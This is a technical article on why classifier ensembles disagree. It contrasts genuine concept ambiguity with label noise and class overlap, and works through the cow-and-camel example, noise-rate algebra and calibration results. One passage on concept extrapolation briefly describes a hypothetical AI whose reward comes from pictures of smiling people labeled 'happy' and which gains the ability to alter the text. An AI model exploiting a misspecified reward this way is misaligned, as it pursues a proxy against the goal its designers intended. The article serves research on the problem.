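# Label noise and class overlap mistaken for concept ambiguity in ensemble disagreement

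## Ensemble disagreement as a sign of an ambiguous concept

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples how to sort new inputs into classes. An ensemble is a group of classifiers for the same task, which can be separate networks or several output heads on a shared network. Engineers have long averaged the members' predictions because the average tends to be more accurate than a typical member. In the 2020s, several research groups began comparing the members' predictions on new, unlabeled inputs. They take disagreement as a sign that the training labels fit more than one concept, and that a person should say which one they meant.

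Ensemble members can also disagree for other reasons. Some of the recorded labels may be wrong (label noise), or the input may not determine the class, because the same picture appears sometimes with one label and sometimes with the other (class overlap). Either can cause disagreement even when only one concept was ever intended, and both are hard to distinguish from real ambiguity.

### Tanks, chest drains and concept extrapolation

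Machine-learning teachers like to tell a story, probably untrue, about an army that trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs of a forest. The network did perfectly, but someone noticed that the photographer had taken all the tank pictures on sunny days and all the empty-forest pictures on cloudy ones, so the network had only learned to measure brightness. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story going back to 1992, which disagree even on whether the tanks had the sun or the clouds, and traces its likely origin to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

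The story's logic holds even though the story is false. Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, uses it to define an *inductive ambiguity*, in which more than one simple concept fits the data and the learner needs to find out which one the user intended. One of these concepts may be much simpler than the rest. In the story, "contains a tank", "sunny day" and "bright pixels" fit the photos equally well, and a learner that always chooses the simplest concept ends up with "bright pixels". The article proposes that the learner notice the ambiguity and ask the user which concept they meant, because the data can't settle it.

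Arbital distinguishes this from the older problem of learning a boundary with as few questions as possible. Suppose the network already classifies by brightness and queries the user about the cases where it is least certain, which would be random fields of pixels at middling brightness. The user, with no idea what is going on, would label each one "not a tank", and the network would learn to count only very bright pictures as tanks. It would then have a more precise boundary for the wrong concept. Questions about borderline cases are useful once the network has the right basic concept, but here that concept is still in doubt.

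Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment under the article that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could work out what was going on, so the hard part would be its motivation rather than its inductive ability. He may well be right about a system that can predict what a person would say about two proposed interpretations of a picture. But the methods discussed here work with ordinary image classifiers, which don't make such predictions.

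Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) describe a better-documented case than the tanks in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. In one set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in the chest as treatment. A classifier can learn to spot the drain, and then does badly on the patients who matter most, those not yet treated. "Collapsed lung" and "chest drain" are rival concepts, meaning rules that fit the labeled training data (the *source data*) about equally well but give different answers on some inputs from the new situation (the *target data*). There is concept ambiguity when the source labels leave two or more rival concepts possible.

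Leask, Armstrong and Gorman eventually built the tank dataset for *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days and fine-tuned a pretrained image model on them. The model separated the training pictures perfectly but performed poorly on an unlabeled set in which tanks and brightness were less closely linked. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier, and a human could tell which one tracked tanks from the two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most. The paper is a company's account of its own product and gives no error rates or description of the method, so it shows little more than that a detector of this kind can work on a case built for it.

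Stuart Armstrong, one of the three, has a broader idea called concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to situations where the features that used to define it no longer occur together. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he gives temperature as an example. The old notion split into the physicist's quantity and the sensation of heat, and nothing in it determines which is the true one. He worries about AI systems whose goals rest on such concepts. In a toy version, the system gets its reward from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" printed on them. The smile and the word always go together until the system gains the ability to change the text. At that point, Armstrong wants it to generate both candidate goals, then either ask or act in a way that does tolerably well on both.

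Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They take a set of human concepts, one of them the intended one, and assume that every pair of concepts has a correlation of exactly 1 on the source data and less than 1 on the target data. They also assume that the labels correlate perfectly with the intended concept on the source data. This second assumption excludes wrong labels by definition, which makes a disagreement between well-fitted classifiers much easier to interpret.

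### A new input need not be an ambiguous one

Concept ambiguity differs from novelty, which is how unlike the source data an input is. Armstrong puts the two on one continuum, but his example at the mild end shows the difference. A car in a new color is novel but unambiguous, because the only extrapolation is the trivial one that it's still a car.

Lee and colleagues use the running example of a source dataset with cows on grass and camels on sand. A photo of a cow in a meadow is novel if the breed never occurs in that dataset, but classifying by animal and classifying by background both give "cow", so there is no disagreement to ask about. A cow on sand is much less strange, since the source data has plenty of cows and plenty of sand and only the combination is new. Yet the two rules disagree on it, because classifying by animal gives "cow" and classifying by background gives "camel".

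We also can't rely on a single classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Agree to Disagree* that a network that relies on the simplest available feature will make confident predictions on inputs wholly unlike its training data, even where more complex features contradict the simple one. This is a major reason to use ensembles. Each member may be confidently wrong, but if the members confidently make different predictions, their disagreement still signals a problem.

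Which concepts count as rivals also depends on the target data, because an ambiguity that never shows up there does no harm. Armstrong's example is a set of images with one handwritten digit above another, where a zero over a zero has the label "zero" and a one over a one has the label "one". Every stroke of every digit predicts the label, so there are hundreds of predictive features, although people see only two, the top digit and the bottom digit. The useful distinction is between the top and bottom digits if the unlabeled images include zeros over ones, but it is a different one if they include digits whose left and right halves don't match.

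The term "ambiguity" is also used in other ways. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) defines novelty as an input's distance from the regions that the training classes span. Its "ambiguity" goes to infinity where two such regions overlap, or where an input is equally far from both. That quantity is closer to class overlap than to a choice between rival concepts.

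### The near-optimal set and the inference from it

Lee and colleagues give a precise form to the idea that several rules fit the same labels. Let *p* be the source distribution, *F* the family of classifiers under consideration (say, every setting of the weights in a given network), and *L*ₚ(*f*) the expected error of classifier *f* on *p*. The near-optimal set at tolerance ε is then

*F*^ε = { *f* ∈ *F* : *L*ₚ(*f*) ≤ ε }.

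The error here is measured over the whole source distribution, not just the training sample, so testing on held-out source data doesn't help distinguish the classifiers in the set. When ε is small, any two of them give nearly identical answers on new source data. For the cow and camel photos, the set contains both the animal rule and the background rule, and more photos of cows on grass won't rule out either.

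The set is far too large to list. Lee and colleagues cut it down by treating two classifiers as the same if they give the same answer on every input in the target dataset. With three target photos and two classes, infinitely many classifiers collapse into at most eight patterns of answers. It's then feasible to look for a few members that cover the patterns, and the detector works like this:

1. Train several classifiers until each one fits the source labels.
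2. Run all of them on the unlabeled target inputs.
3. Flag the inputs on which they differ most. Lee and colleagues add up the distances |*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *f*ⱼ(*x*)| between the outputs of all pairs of members and take the inputs with the highest totals.
4. Ask a person to label the flagged inputs, and keep the member that gets the most of them right.

This can take very few labels. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 target labels to choose between two heads, and on one benchmark a single label was enough. With 4 labels, their method, DivDis, beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128. For these comparisons, they had removed from the datasets every source photo that broke the correlation between label and background (or its equivalent), so they knew beforehand that a rival concept existed.

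Step 3 infers that there are rival concepts from the fact that classifiers disagree, because rival concepts produce disagreement. This inference holds only if nothing else produces disagreement among classifiers that fit the source data, and Lee and colleagues themselves supply a counterexample. Any classifier can be paired with a second one that gives the opposite answer on every target input. The two disagree completely but use exactly the same features. DivDis has a training term that discourages this pairing, but the problem with the inference is not limited to it.

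The definition of the near-optimal set doesn't solve this problem either, because it admits classifiers based only on their average error. The rule "camel, except for pictures very much like this one" makes so few errors that it passes any realistic tolerance, so the set includes it along with the animal rule and the background rule, even though nobody would call it a rival concept. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, raised a similar worry about values that flip sign at some arbitrary moment, Armstrong answered that he would ignore extrapolations that flip for no reason, unless the evidence hints at a flip. That seems sensible, but a wrong label is false evidence of a flip.

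Wrong labels can also exclude the intended concept from the near-optimal set. If 5 percent of the source labels are wrong, the intended concept has a measured error of 5 percent, so a tolerance of 1 percent rules it out.

### Three photos with the same vote

Suppose someone trains a ten-member ensemble to tell cows from camels. The source photos show cows on grass and camels on sand. Each member trains on a different subset of the photos, a method Pagliardini and colleagues describe as a classic way to make an ensemble diverse. One photo clearly shows a camel on sand, but somebody labeled it "cow" by mistake. If each subset holds half of the photos, about five of the ten members will have trained on the mislabeled photo.

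The members now split evenly on each of three target photos, with five votes for cow and five for camel. The table shows the members' probabilities for "cow".

| Photo | What it shows | Five members | Other five | Average | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A cow on sand | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 | Five learned the animal, five the background |
| B | Something too dark to make out | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | The picture fits either class |
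| C | A clear camel on sand, much like the mislabeled source photo | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | Five trained on the wrong label |

Only the split on photo A reveals rival concepts. It is *hypothesis-driven disagreement*, because the members have learned different rules. Photos B and C show *noise-driven disagreement*. On photo B, all ten members score the two classes almost equally, and small random differences in training determine which class each one picks. On photo C, the animal rule and the background rule both give the answer "camel", and the members disagree because only some of them trained on one mislabeled example.

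The even split on photo A may not happen in practice, because members that differ only in their training data often all learn the same easy rule. An ordinary ensemble can therefore agree despite a real ambiguity, as well as disagree because of noise. Lee and colleagues tested this on bird photos in which every waterbird in the source data had water behind it and every landbird had land. They scored each method by its lowest accuracy across the combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two got 34.8 percent, and using a person's labels to choose between its members raised that only to 36.0 percent. DivDis, which trains its heads to differ on the target data, reached 82.4 percent.

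A detector that counts votes or averages the predictions cannot tell the three photos apart. Pairwise distances separate the dark photo, B, from the other two. Counting each pair of members once, the distances add up to 24.0 for photo A, 22.5 for photo C and only 2.5 for photo B. The epistemic score, which measures how far confident members contradict one another, ranks the photos in the same order. But A ranks above C only because 0.98 is slightly more extreme than 0.95. If the five members had memorized the wrong label slightly better, C would have ranked first.

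Mistaking one kind of disagreement for the other causes two problems. The first is that it wastes questions. A person asked to label photo B can only guess or say they don't know. Asked about photo C, the person correctly says "camel", but that doesn't help decide between animal and background. The answer may even do harm, because step 4 keeps the member with the most correct answers. The five members that never saw the bad photo get credit for this one, and some of them may well be background classifiers.

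False alarms also make the real ambiguity harder to find. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target photos are like A, 60 are like B and 120 are like C, and the members agree on the rest. The *mix rate*, Daniels and colleagues' term for the share of target inputs on which the rival concepts differ, is then 2 percent, but the vote splits on 20 percent. If a person labels 16 of the 200 split photos, picked at random, fewer than two will be like A on average, and about one time in six none will be. The labels then provide no evidence against the background rule, so the selection step can pick a background classifier, which will label every cow on sand as a camel.

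## How mislabeled training examples make ensemble members disagree

In photo C, a single mislabeled camel was enough to split the vote. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that 8.0 to 38.5 percent of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong. Errors on this scale cause disagreement in two ways. They make more classifiers look good, and networks that fit every training label learn the wrong labels too. The amount of disagreement depends on where the errors fall.

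### Where the errors fall

Label noise is symmetric when every label has the same chance η of being wrong. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, give the example of a COVID rapid test with a fixed failure rate. Under class-dependent noise, the chance of an error varies with the true class, as when doctors reading chest X-rays misdiagnose one disease more often than another. Under input-dependent noise, the chance of an error varies with the input. In one common form, which Semenova and colleagues call margin noise, mistakes cluster near the boundary between the classes.

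In the cow and camel example, a labeler who sometimes hits the wrong key produces symmetric noise. A labeler who recognizes cows reliably but sometimes mistakes a camel for a cow produces class-dependent noise. A labeler who mistakes every camel that is lying down for a cow produces input-dependent noise, which behaves very differently from the other two kinds.

### More classifiers pass as good

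Take two classes with symmetric noise at a rate η below one half. Suppose a classifier *f* differs from the true rule on a fraction *d* of source inputs. Where *f* is right, the recorded label contradicts it with probability η. Where *f* is wrong, the label contradicts it with probability 1 − η, because only a correct label can expose the mistake. The measured error is therefore

*L*(*f*) = η(1 − *d*) + (1 − η)*d* = η + (1 − 2η)*d*.

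The η at the front is a floor that even the true rule can't get below. Real mistakes still add to the error, but each one counts for only 1 − 2η of its full weight, because some of the wrong labels happen to match the classifier's own mistakes. If we accept every classifier within ε of the floor, *f* gets in whenever

*d* ≤ ε / (1 − 2η).

With ε = 0.02 and clean labels, an accepted classifier can differ from the true rule on at most 2 percent of source inputs. At η = 0.3 it can differ on up to 5 percent, and at η = 0.45 on up to 20 percent. Two accepted classifiers can make their mistakes on different inputs, so they can disagree on up to twice as many inputs. These are upper limits, and training may never produce the worst classifiers that the tolerance allows. The limits apply only to the source distribution, and the target data may contain far more of the inputs on which the classifiers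 differ.

The absolute tolerance that Lee and colleagues use makes no allowance for the floor, so a tolerance below η excludes every classifier, including the intended concept. Raising the tolerance above η fixes this, but someone who doesn't know the noise rate can't tell how much of the new tolerance the floor uses up. With 5 percent noise and a tolerance of 10 percent, even classifiers that differ from the true rule on 5.6 percent of inputs pass.

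Label noise can also admit a rival concept that clean labels would rule out. Suppose 3 percent of the source photos show cows on sand, and the background rule gets all of them wrong. With clean labels its error is 3 percent, which exceeds a tolerance of 2 percent. At η = 0.3 its error is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 percent above the noise floor, which is within the tolerance. If some members then learn the background and others the animal, their disagreement is hypothesis-driven, even though the rival concept survived only because of the noise. Asking a person about a cow on sand would be the right response here. So disagreement produced by a noisy dataset isn't necessarily spurious.

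Small samples make this worse. In a set of 1,000 photos, those 3 percent are 30 cows on sand. At η = 0.45, the probability that at least half of the 30 are labeled "camel" is more than one in three. When that happens, the background rule fits the source labels at least as well as the animal rule does.

Semenova and colleagues study the same widening under the name *Rashomon set*, meaning all models whose error is within a tolerance θ of the best model's. Because the tolerance is relative, their set can't be empty. They remark that uniform noise does change the set, although one would expect it to raise every model's error equally and leave the set unchanged. Their main argument is that noise makes measured error more variable, so models do worse on held-out data, and analysts respond by switching to a simpler family of models, a larger fraction of which is close to the best. *Amazing Things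 Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) later repeats this as one theory of why so many real datasets have many good models. But people who build ensembles often keep the same network whatever the noise, so results for a fixed family are more relevant.

For that case, Semenova and colleagues define *pattern diversity*. They take every distinct pattern of answers that the near-best models give on the training inputs, and compute the average fraction of inputs on which two patterns differ. If the best model has error *L*, they prove that the diversity is at most

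2(*L* + θ)(1 − (*L* + θ)) + 2θ.

With θ = 0.02, this upper bound on diversity rises from about 8 percent at *L* = 0 to about 48 percent at *L* = 0.3. Diversity may not rise with it, however, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't derive a lower bound.

The experiments therefore matter more than the theorem. The researchers took 12 tabular datasets and flipped up to 25 percent of the labels, with 25 random draws at each noise level. For each draw, they computed the full set of near-best sparse decision trees of depth 4. On average, both the number of such trees and the number of distinct patterns rose with noise. Pattern diversity rose for most datasets but stayed about the same for two, probably because those were already noisy. Small trees on tabular data are very different from image networks, and the researchers measured diversity on training inputs rather than new ones. Still, the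 direction matches what we would expect from the algebra above.

### What this means for a single prediction

To study how label noise affects individual cases, Nagaraj and colleagues treated the labels of five clinical datasets as true, then flipped 5, 20 or 40 percent of the positive ones. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on the noisy labels, either ignoring the noise or using a standard correction for it. For logistic regression on a patient mortality dataset with 40 percent of positives flipped, the correction cut the true error from 33.2 to 19.4 percent.

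It did not change what they call *regret*, the share of cases in which a prediction looks right but is wrong, or looks wrong but is right, which stayed at 19.5 percent. A binary prediction's apparent correctness differs from its real correctness exactly where the label is flipped, so regret equals the share of flipped labels, which better training can't change. Even with only 5 percent of positives flipped, over half of the cases in every dataset were open to doubt, because any recorded negative might have been a positive.

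As a remedy, they deliberately build an ensemble whose members disagree because of label noise. Using a model of how the errors arise, they randomly sample which labels might be wrong, flip those back, and train a classifier on the result, repeating this many times. Each member trains on a different guess about the errors, so where members disagree, the prediction depends on which labels were wrong.

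Nagaraj and colleagues tried this on 992 experiments testing whether stretches of DNA regulate genes, using each experiment's p-value as its chance of a false positive. They withheld the 20 percent of predictions with the most disagreement. The remaining predictions picked out successful experiments more often than when they withheld predictions based on the model's own confidence, and they report a gain of 10.7 percent. Disagreement was useful there even though no one assumed that the labels fit a second concept. The method does need a correct noise model, which few people have. They also call one of their scores "ambiguity", but it estimates the chance of a mistake and is unrelated to rival concepts.

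### Networks that fit every label copy the wrong ones

Large networks can fit every training label, including wrong ones. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, tested how such networks classify new images. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes, and relabeled each photo as "animal" or "object". Then they changed the label of 30 percent of the cats to "object", which made about 3 percent of all the training labels wrong. They trained a large image network on these labels until it matched every one.

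The network called roughly 30 percent of the test cats objects and classified the other animals largely as before, although it had never seen the label "cat" and might have spread its errors over all the animals. In another experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal gave the images of one class the label of another with probability *p*, and varied *p* from 0 to 1. The network's rate of wrong answers stayed close to *p* throughout, whereas an ideal classifier would ignore the wrong labels until *p* reached one half and then switch to them completely.

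The likely reason is that these classifiers behave locally. The simplest local method, the nearest-neighbor classifier, gives a new input the label of the most similar training example. If 30 percent of the training cats are labeled "object", then about 30 percent of new cats will be closest to a mislabeled cat and get the label "object" too. Nakkiran and Bansal prove that nearest-neighbor classifiers reproduce noise this way under mild conditions, and they take this as a hint about networks. The cat result didn't hold for a simpler network that can't reliably tell cats from dogs.

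Suppose now that two ensemble members each copy a wrong label onto a given new input with probability η, independently of each other. They disagree when exactly one of them does so, which happens with probability

η(1 − η) + (1 − η)η = 2η(1 − η).

At η = 0.2, ensemble members disagree on 32 percent of inputs, even if every input is clear and nobody could think of a rival concept. The table compares this disagreement with the widening of the near-optimal set, for two classes, symmetric noise and a tolerance of 0.02 above the floor.

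| Noise rate η | Most an accepted classifier can differ from the true rule | Most two accepted classifiers can disagree | Disagreement from independent copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| 0.08 | 2.4% | 4.8% | 14.7% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 32.0% |
| 0.3 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 42.0% |
| 0.385 | 8.7% | 17.4% | 47.4% |
| 0.45 | 20.0% | 40.0% | 49.5% |

At ordinary noise rates, copying is by far the larger effect. Members that copy errors disagree much more than any two members of the near-optimal set could, because they are outside that set. A member that copies errors at η = 0.2 differs from the true rule on 20 percent of inputs. Its training error is zero, but its error on fresh source data is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 32 percent, which is 12 points above the 20 percent floor.

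Held-out source data can expose copying, but it can't distinguish between the classifiers in the near-optimal set. The detector's first step is to train each classifier until it fits the source labels, which is bad advice for noisy data if taken literally.

To study how a whole ensemble votes, Nakkiran and Bansal also trained 100 kernel regression classifiers, each on 5,000 handwritten digits, after relabeling 40 percent of the zeros as ones. They expected the votes on a new zero to split about 60 to 40. Over all test digits, the votes differed from the expected proportions by 0.036 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weaker support than it seems, because the average could hide a fairly large error on the zeros. Only about a tenth of the digits are zeros, and the other nine classes had no label noise.

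If the votes split that way, a detector would flag legible zeros as some of the inputs the members disagree on most, even though the majority would still classify them correctly. Nakkiran and Bansal observed that ensembles come much closer than their individual members to the ideal classifier, especially when the labels are noisy. So label noise may cause most of an ensemble's disagreement while doing little harm to its predictions.

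### When the members share their training data

Each classifier in the digits experiment had its own random label errors, but a real dataset has only one set. If every member trains on the whole dataset, they all train on the same wrong labels, and the independence assumed by 2η(1 − η) can fail. On a mislabeled training photo, for example, members that fit every label all give the same wrong answer. Two nearest-neighbor classifiers with the same training data agree on every input, however noisy the labels.

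Training members on random subsets, as in the cow-and-camel ensemble, brings back part of the disagreement. Suppose each of two nearest-neighbor classifiers gets a random half of the photos. For a new input, the closest photo that at least one of them has is in both halves with probability 1/3, and then they give the same answer. Otherwise they rely on different photos, which were mislabeled independently. If the nearby photos all truly belong to one class, the members disagree on a fraction (2/3) × 2η(1 − η) of inputs, which is 21 percent at η = 0.2.

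Networks are harder to predict, because random starting weights and the order of the examples can change how far a wrong label's influence reaches. Nakkiran and Bansal report that reusing a single training set gave the same behavior for neural networks and decision trees, but they give no figures. This can't happen with methods that have no randomness in training, such as kernel regression.

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image networks with the same architecture on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photos each. Pairs with different photos and different starting weights disagreed on 34.8 percent of the test images. Pairs with the same photos still disagreed on 30.7 percent when only the starting weights differed, and on 30.2 percent when only the photo order differed. Sharing the data removed surprisingly little disagreement. The paper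 describes no added label noise, so these figures don't show how often two networks copy the same wrong label, which could be more common than the overall disagreement suggests.

The paper's main finding is that the disagreement rate roughly equals the error rate on test images, which was about 34 percent in all of these settings. Nakkiran and Bansal had found this for networks trained on separate data. Jiang and colleagues extended it to networks trained on the same data and explained it by calibration, meaning that the members' vote shares match how often each answer is correct. On inputs where a fraction *q* of the members vote for the first of two classes, two members picked at random disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). If the votes are calibrated, the first class is the correct label for a fraction *q* of these inputs, so a random member is also wrong with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*).

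This is the copying formula with the vote share in place of the noise rate. It also shows why a high disagreement rate on its own is poor evidence of rival concepts: among calibrated members, the rate measures how often they will contradict the labels, whatever the reason. If they disagree on 30 percent of new source data, for example, the classifiers are wrong roughly 30 percent of the time, but the cause could be label noise, class overlap or rival concepts.

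Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, replied that the theorem is close to circular. Calibration in this sense is such a strong condition that the equality follows almost immediately, and checking it on new data requires the labels the method was supposed to avoid needing. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as disagreement rose, both on ordinary test images and on a set drawn partly from another source. Yet test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the link between the two seems better supported than the theorem's explanation for it.

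Kirsch and Gal's other criticism, that the disagreement rate measures total uncertainty, matters more for detecting ambiguity. Total uncertainty combines epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which classifier is right, with aleatoric uncertainty, which more data of the same kind would not reduce. They argue that the aleatoric part generally dominates on data like the training data. The epistemic score is meant to remove that part, and experiments that inject label noise test how well it does so.

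### Stopping before the network learns the errors

The standard remedy for copying wrong labels is early stopping, which means ending training before the network fits every label. In a set of 100 similar photos of camels on sand, five might be labeled "cow". At the start of training, each photo has about the same influence on the network's weights, so the 95 correct labels outweigh the five wrong ones. Once the network confidently answers "camel", the 95 correctly labeled photos produce almost no error, and their influence fades. The five wrong labels then produce most of the remaining error, and further training makes the network fit them. If every ensemble member stops training before that point, they all answer "camel" on new photos of this kind.

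Nakkiran and Bansal followed one network through training on noisy CIFAR-10 labels. Early on, its predictions reproduced little of the noise on either the training or the test images. As training continued, the noise appeared in its predictions on both sets at nearly the same rate. They saw a similar effect in kernel regression when they varied regularization, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely. Neither experiment measured disagreement between ensemble members, but members that haven't learned the wrong labels won't disagree because of them.

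Choosing when to stop training doesn't require clean labels if the noise is symmetric. Ranking classifiers by η + (1 − 2η)*d* gives the same order as ranking them by true error, so a large enough set of noisy held-out labels can still be used to identify the better stopping point.

Early stopping doesn't shrink the wider near-optimal set, because the noisy labels still can't rule out the extra classifiers. If a network has learned the background rule, a few correctly labeled photos of cows on sand conflict with that rule, much as mislabeled photos do, so they also take longer to learn. Stopping early can therefore keep the network from fitting the only source photos that show whether the label depends on the animal or the background. Methods that look for mislabeled examples can also flag genuine exceptions as errors.

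### Errors that make the members agree

So far, noise has only added disagreement. Systematic input-dependent noise can do the opposite. Let η(*x*) be the chance that the label of input *x* is wrong, and let *c* be the true rule. The measured error of a classifier becomes

*L*(*f*) = E[η(*x*)] + E[(1 − 2η(*x*)) · 𝟙{*f*(*x*) ≠ *c*(*x*)}],

where E is the average over source inputs and 𝟙 is 1 when *f* differs from the true rule and 0 otherwise. Wherever η(*x*) is above one half, the factor 1 − 2η(*x*) is negative. On those inputs, a classifier *lowers* its measured error by making the labeler's mistake.

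The labeler described earlier takes camels lying down for cows. If these camels make up 4 percent of the source photos, 90 percent of them carry the label "cow", and every other label is correct, the true rule has a measured error of 3.6 percent. The labeler's rule, which calls every camel lying down a cow but otherwise follows the true rule, has a measured error of 0.4 percent. A tolerance of 2 percentage points above the best classifier's error therefore admits the labeler's rule and excludes the true one. If the same number of wrong labels were spread evenly over all the photos, the true rule would have the lowest expected error of any classifier.

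On new photos of camels lying down, members that stopped early would tend to agree on "cow". Two members that copy labels independently would still disagree on 18 percent of them (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18). Early stopping therefore removes the only sign that the labels are wrong. More photos from the same labeler would only make the members more confident in "cow".

None of the experiments above tests this directly, but the one in which Nakkiran and Bansal relabeled a class with probability *p* comes close. The relabeled class is a group of images that the network can recognize, just as it could recognize camels lying down. When *p* was near 1, the network gave the wrong answer for nearly the whole class. If two networks each give that answer for 95 percent of the class, they can disagree on at most 10 percent of it. Theory helps less because it often assumes that the problem doesn't occur. Nagaraj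 and colleagues, for example, assume that every label is more likely right than wrong.

A labeler who calls a camel lying down a cow about half the time falls between these extremes. For those photos, η(*x*) is one half and 1 − 2η(*x*) is zero, so either answer gives the same measured error and the members can split evenly. You can't tell from the recorded labels alone whether the labeler was confused or the photos really belong to both classes.

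## How overlapping classes make ensemble members disagree

A labeler who marks half of the camels that are lying down as cows is making mistakes that a more careful person could correct from the same photos. Photo B, the one too dark to make out, shows a different problem, called class overlap. Suppose a camera takes many such photos at night while a ranger beside it writes down whether each animal is a cow or a camel. If 55 percent of the animals are cows, then 55 percent of these nearly identical black photos are labeled "cow" and 45 percent are labeled "camel", even though every label is correct.

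### The error that even the best classifier makes

The conditional probability *p*(*y*|*x*) is how often inputs that look exactly like *x* have the label *y*. Classes overlap at *x* when more than one label has a probability above zero. For two classes, *p*(*x*) is the probability that the label is "cow". The best possible classifier, *f*\*, always picks the more likely class, and is wrong with probability min(*p*(*x*), 1 − *p*(*x*)). If a tenth of the photos are dark and the rest are clear, even *f*\* gets 4.5 percent of all photos wrong. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, put this error in a separate "noise" term that doesn't depend on the model.

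Relabeling can't fix the overlap, because the ranger would give the same labels again. Someone who has only the photos would have to guess, or might label them all "cow", which would hide the overlap in the dataset without making the next dark photo any easier to classify. Better input, such as from a flash or a heat sensor, does help. It would move *p*(*x*) toward 0 or 1, because the animals are distinct and only look alike in the dark photos.

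Overlap widens the near-optimal set much as label noise does. Each disagreement with *f*\* adds to the error in proportion to |2*p*(*x*) − 1|, which is only 0.1 on the dark photos. Calling all of them camels therefore adds one percentage point to the error. With a tolerance of two points above the best classifier's error, any rule that is right about the clear photos is in the set, whatever it does with the dark ones. More data helps slowly, since it takes about 270 labeled dark photos to have a 95 percent chance that most of the labels are "cow".

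### Votes can split when probabilities barely differ

Overlapping classes don't force ensemble members to disagree. With enough data, every member could learn that the dark photos show cows 55 percent of the time, output 0.55 and vote "cow". In practice, members' outputs differ slightly from 0.55, and how much this matters depends on how we measure disagreement.

*How many classifiers do we need?* (Kim, Theisen and colleagues, 2024) uses a common definition of disagreement, the probability that two classifiers predict different classes. By this definition, the ensemble disagrees as much on photo B as on photo A, the cow on sand. The ten members split five to five on both photos, so two different members picked at random predict different animals 56 percent of the time. But their probabilities are far apart on photo A and differ by at most 0.1 on photo B, where all ten are close to 0.5, the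 point at which a vote switches class. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles, would count the split on photo A as epistemic uncertainty and the near-even probabilities on photo B as aleatoric uncertainty.

Comparing members' probabilities can also overstate their disagreement. If one member gives "camel" a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.60, they cast the same vote, yet their probabilities are more than three times as far apart as those of the two groups on photo B. With three or more classes, members can agree on "camel" and still differ over how to divide the remaining probability between "cow" and "horse". *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) reports that such differences over unlikely classes substantially increase the usual pairwise measures. It proposes a score that gives little weight to these differences because they don't change the decision.

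### Why probabilities also spread most at overlap

For two classes, a network typically computes a score *z*, called a logit, which can be any number. The logistic function then turns it into a probability, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). The slope of this function is

d*p*/d*z* = *p*(1 − *p*),

which is largest at *p* = 0.5 and falls toward zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. The same variation in the logits therefore produces more variation in the probabilities where the classes overlap.

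On photo B, the two groups of members have logits of about +0.2 and −0.2, a gap of 0.4. Around *p* = 0.5, this logit gap produces a probability gap of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. Around *p* = 0.95, the same logit gap produces a probability gap of 0.4 × 0.0475 = 0.019, about a fifth as much. The table extends the calculation. For its last column, the members' logits follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the gap of 0.4 covers one standard deviation either side of the mean.

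| Probability at the middle logit | Slope *p*(1 − *p*) | Probability gap | Chance that two members vote differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 50% |
| 0.55 | 0.248 | 0.099 | 27% |
| 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.096 | 4% |
| 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.064 | under 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.019 | under 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.004 | under 0.01% |

Both measures peak where the classes overlap, but vote disagreement peaks much more sharply. If the target data contains no photos like A, a detector that selects the inputs with the largest probability distances will still return some inputs, and they may well be the ones where the classes overlap.

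*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2023), a review of work on signals such as brain and heart recordings, shows the same effect by simulation. As the simulated classes moved apart, the variance of the probabilities shrank, although the variance of the logits was held fixed. The review suggests measuring the variance of the logits instead. That removes the effect of the slope, but it exaggerates differences that hardly matter. Members that output 0.999 and 0.9999 are 2.3 apart in logits, almost six times the gap on photo B, even though both are practically certain.

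The expression *p*(1 − *p*) also sets an upper limit on disagreement. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) points out that if the members' average probability is *w*, the variance of their probabilities can't exceed *w*(1 − *w*), which leaves little room to disagree when *w* is near 1. But overlap doesn't make the variance reach this limit. It only amplifies differences between members that have another cause. In that paper's experiments, the variance among plausible models was small where there were many labeled points with mixed labels, and large where no data constrained the models.

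The slope also affects the epistemic score, because *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) shows that the variance of the probabilities is the leading term in a series expansion of that score.

### Disagreement follows the members' own uncertainty

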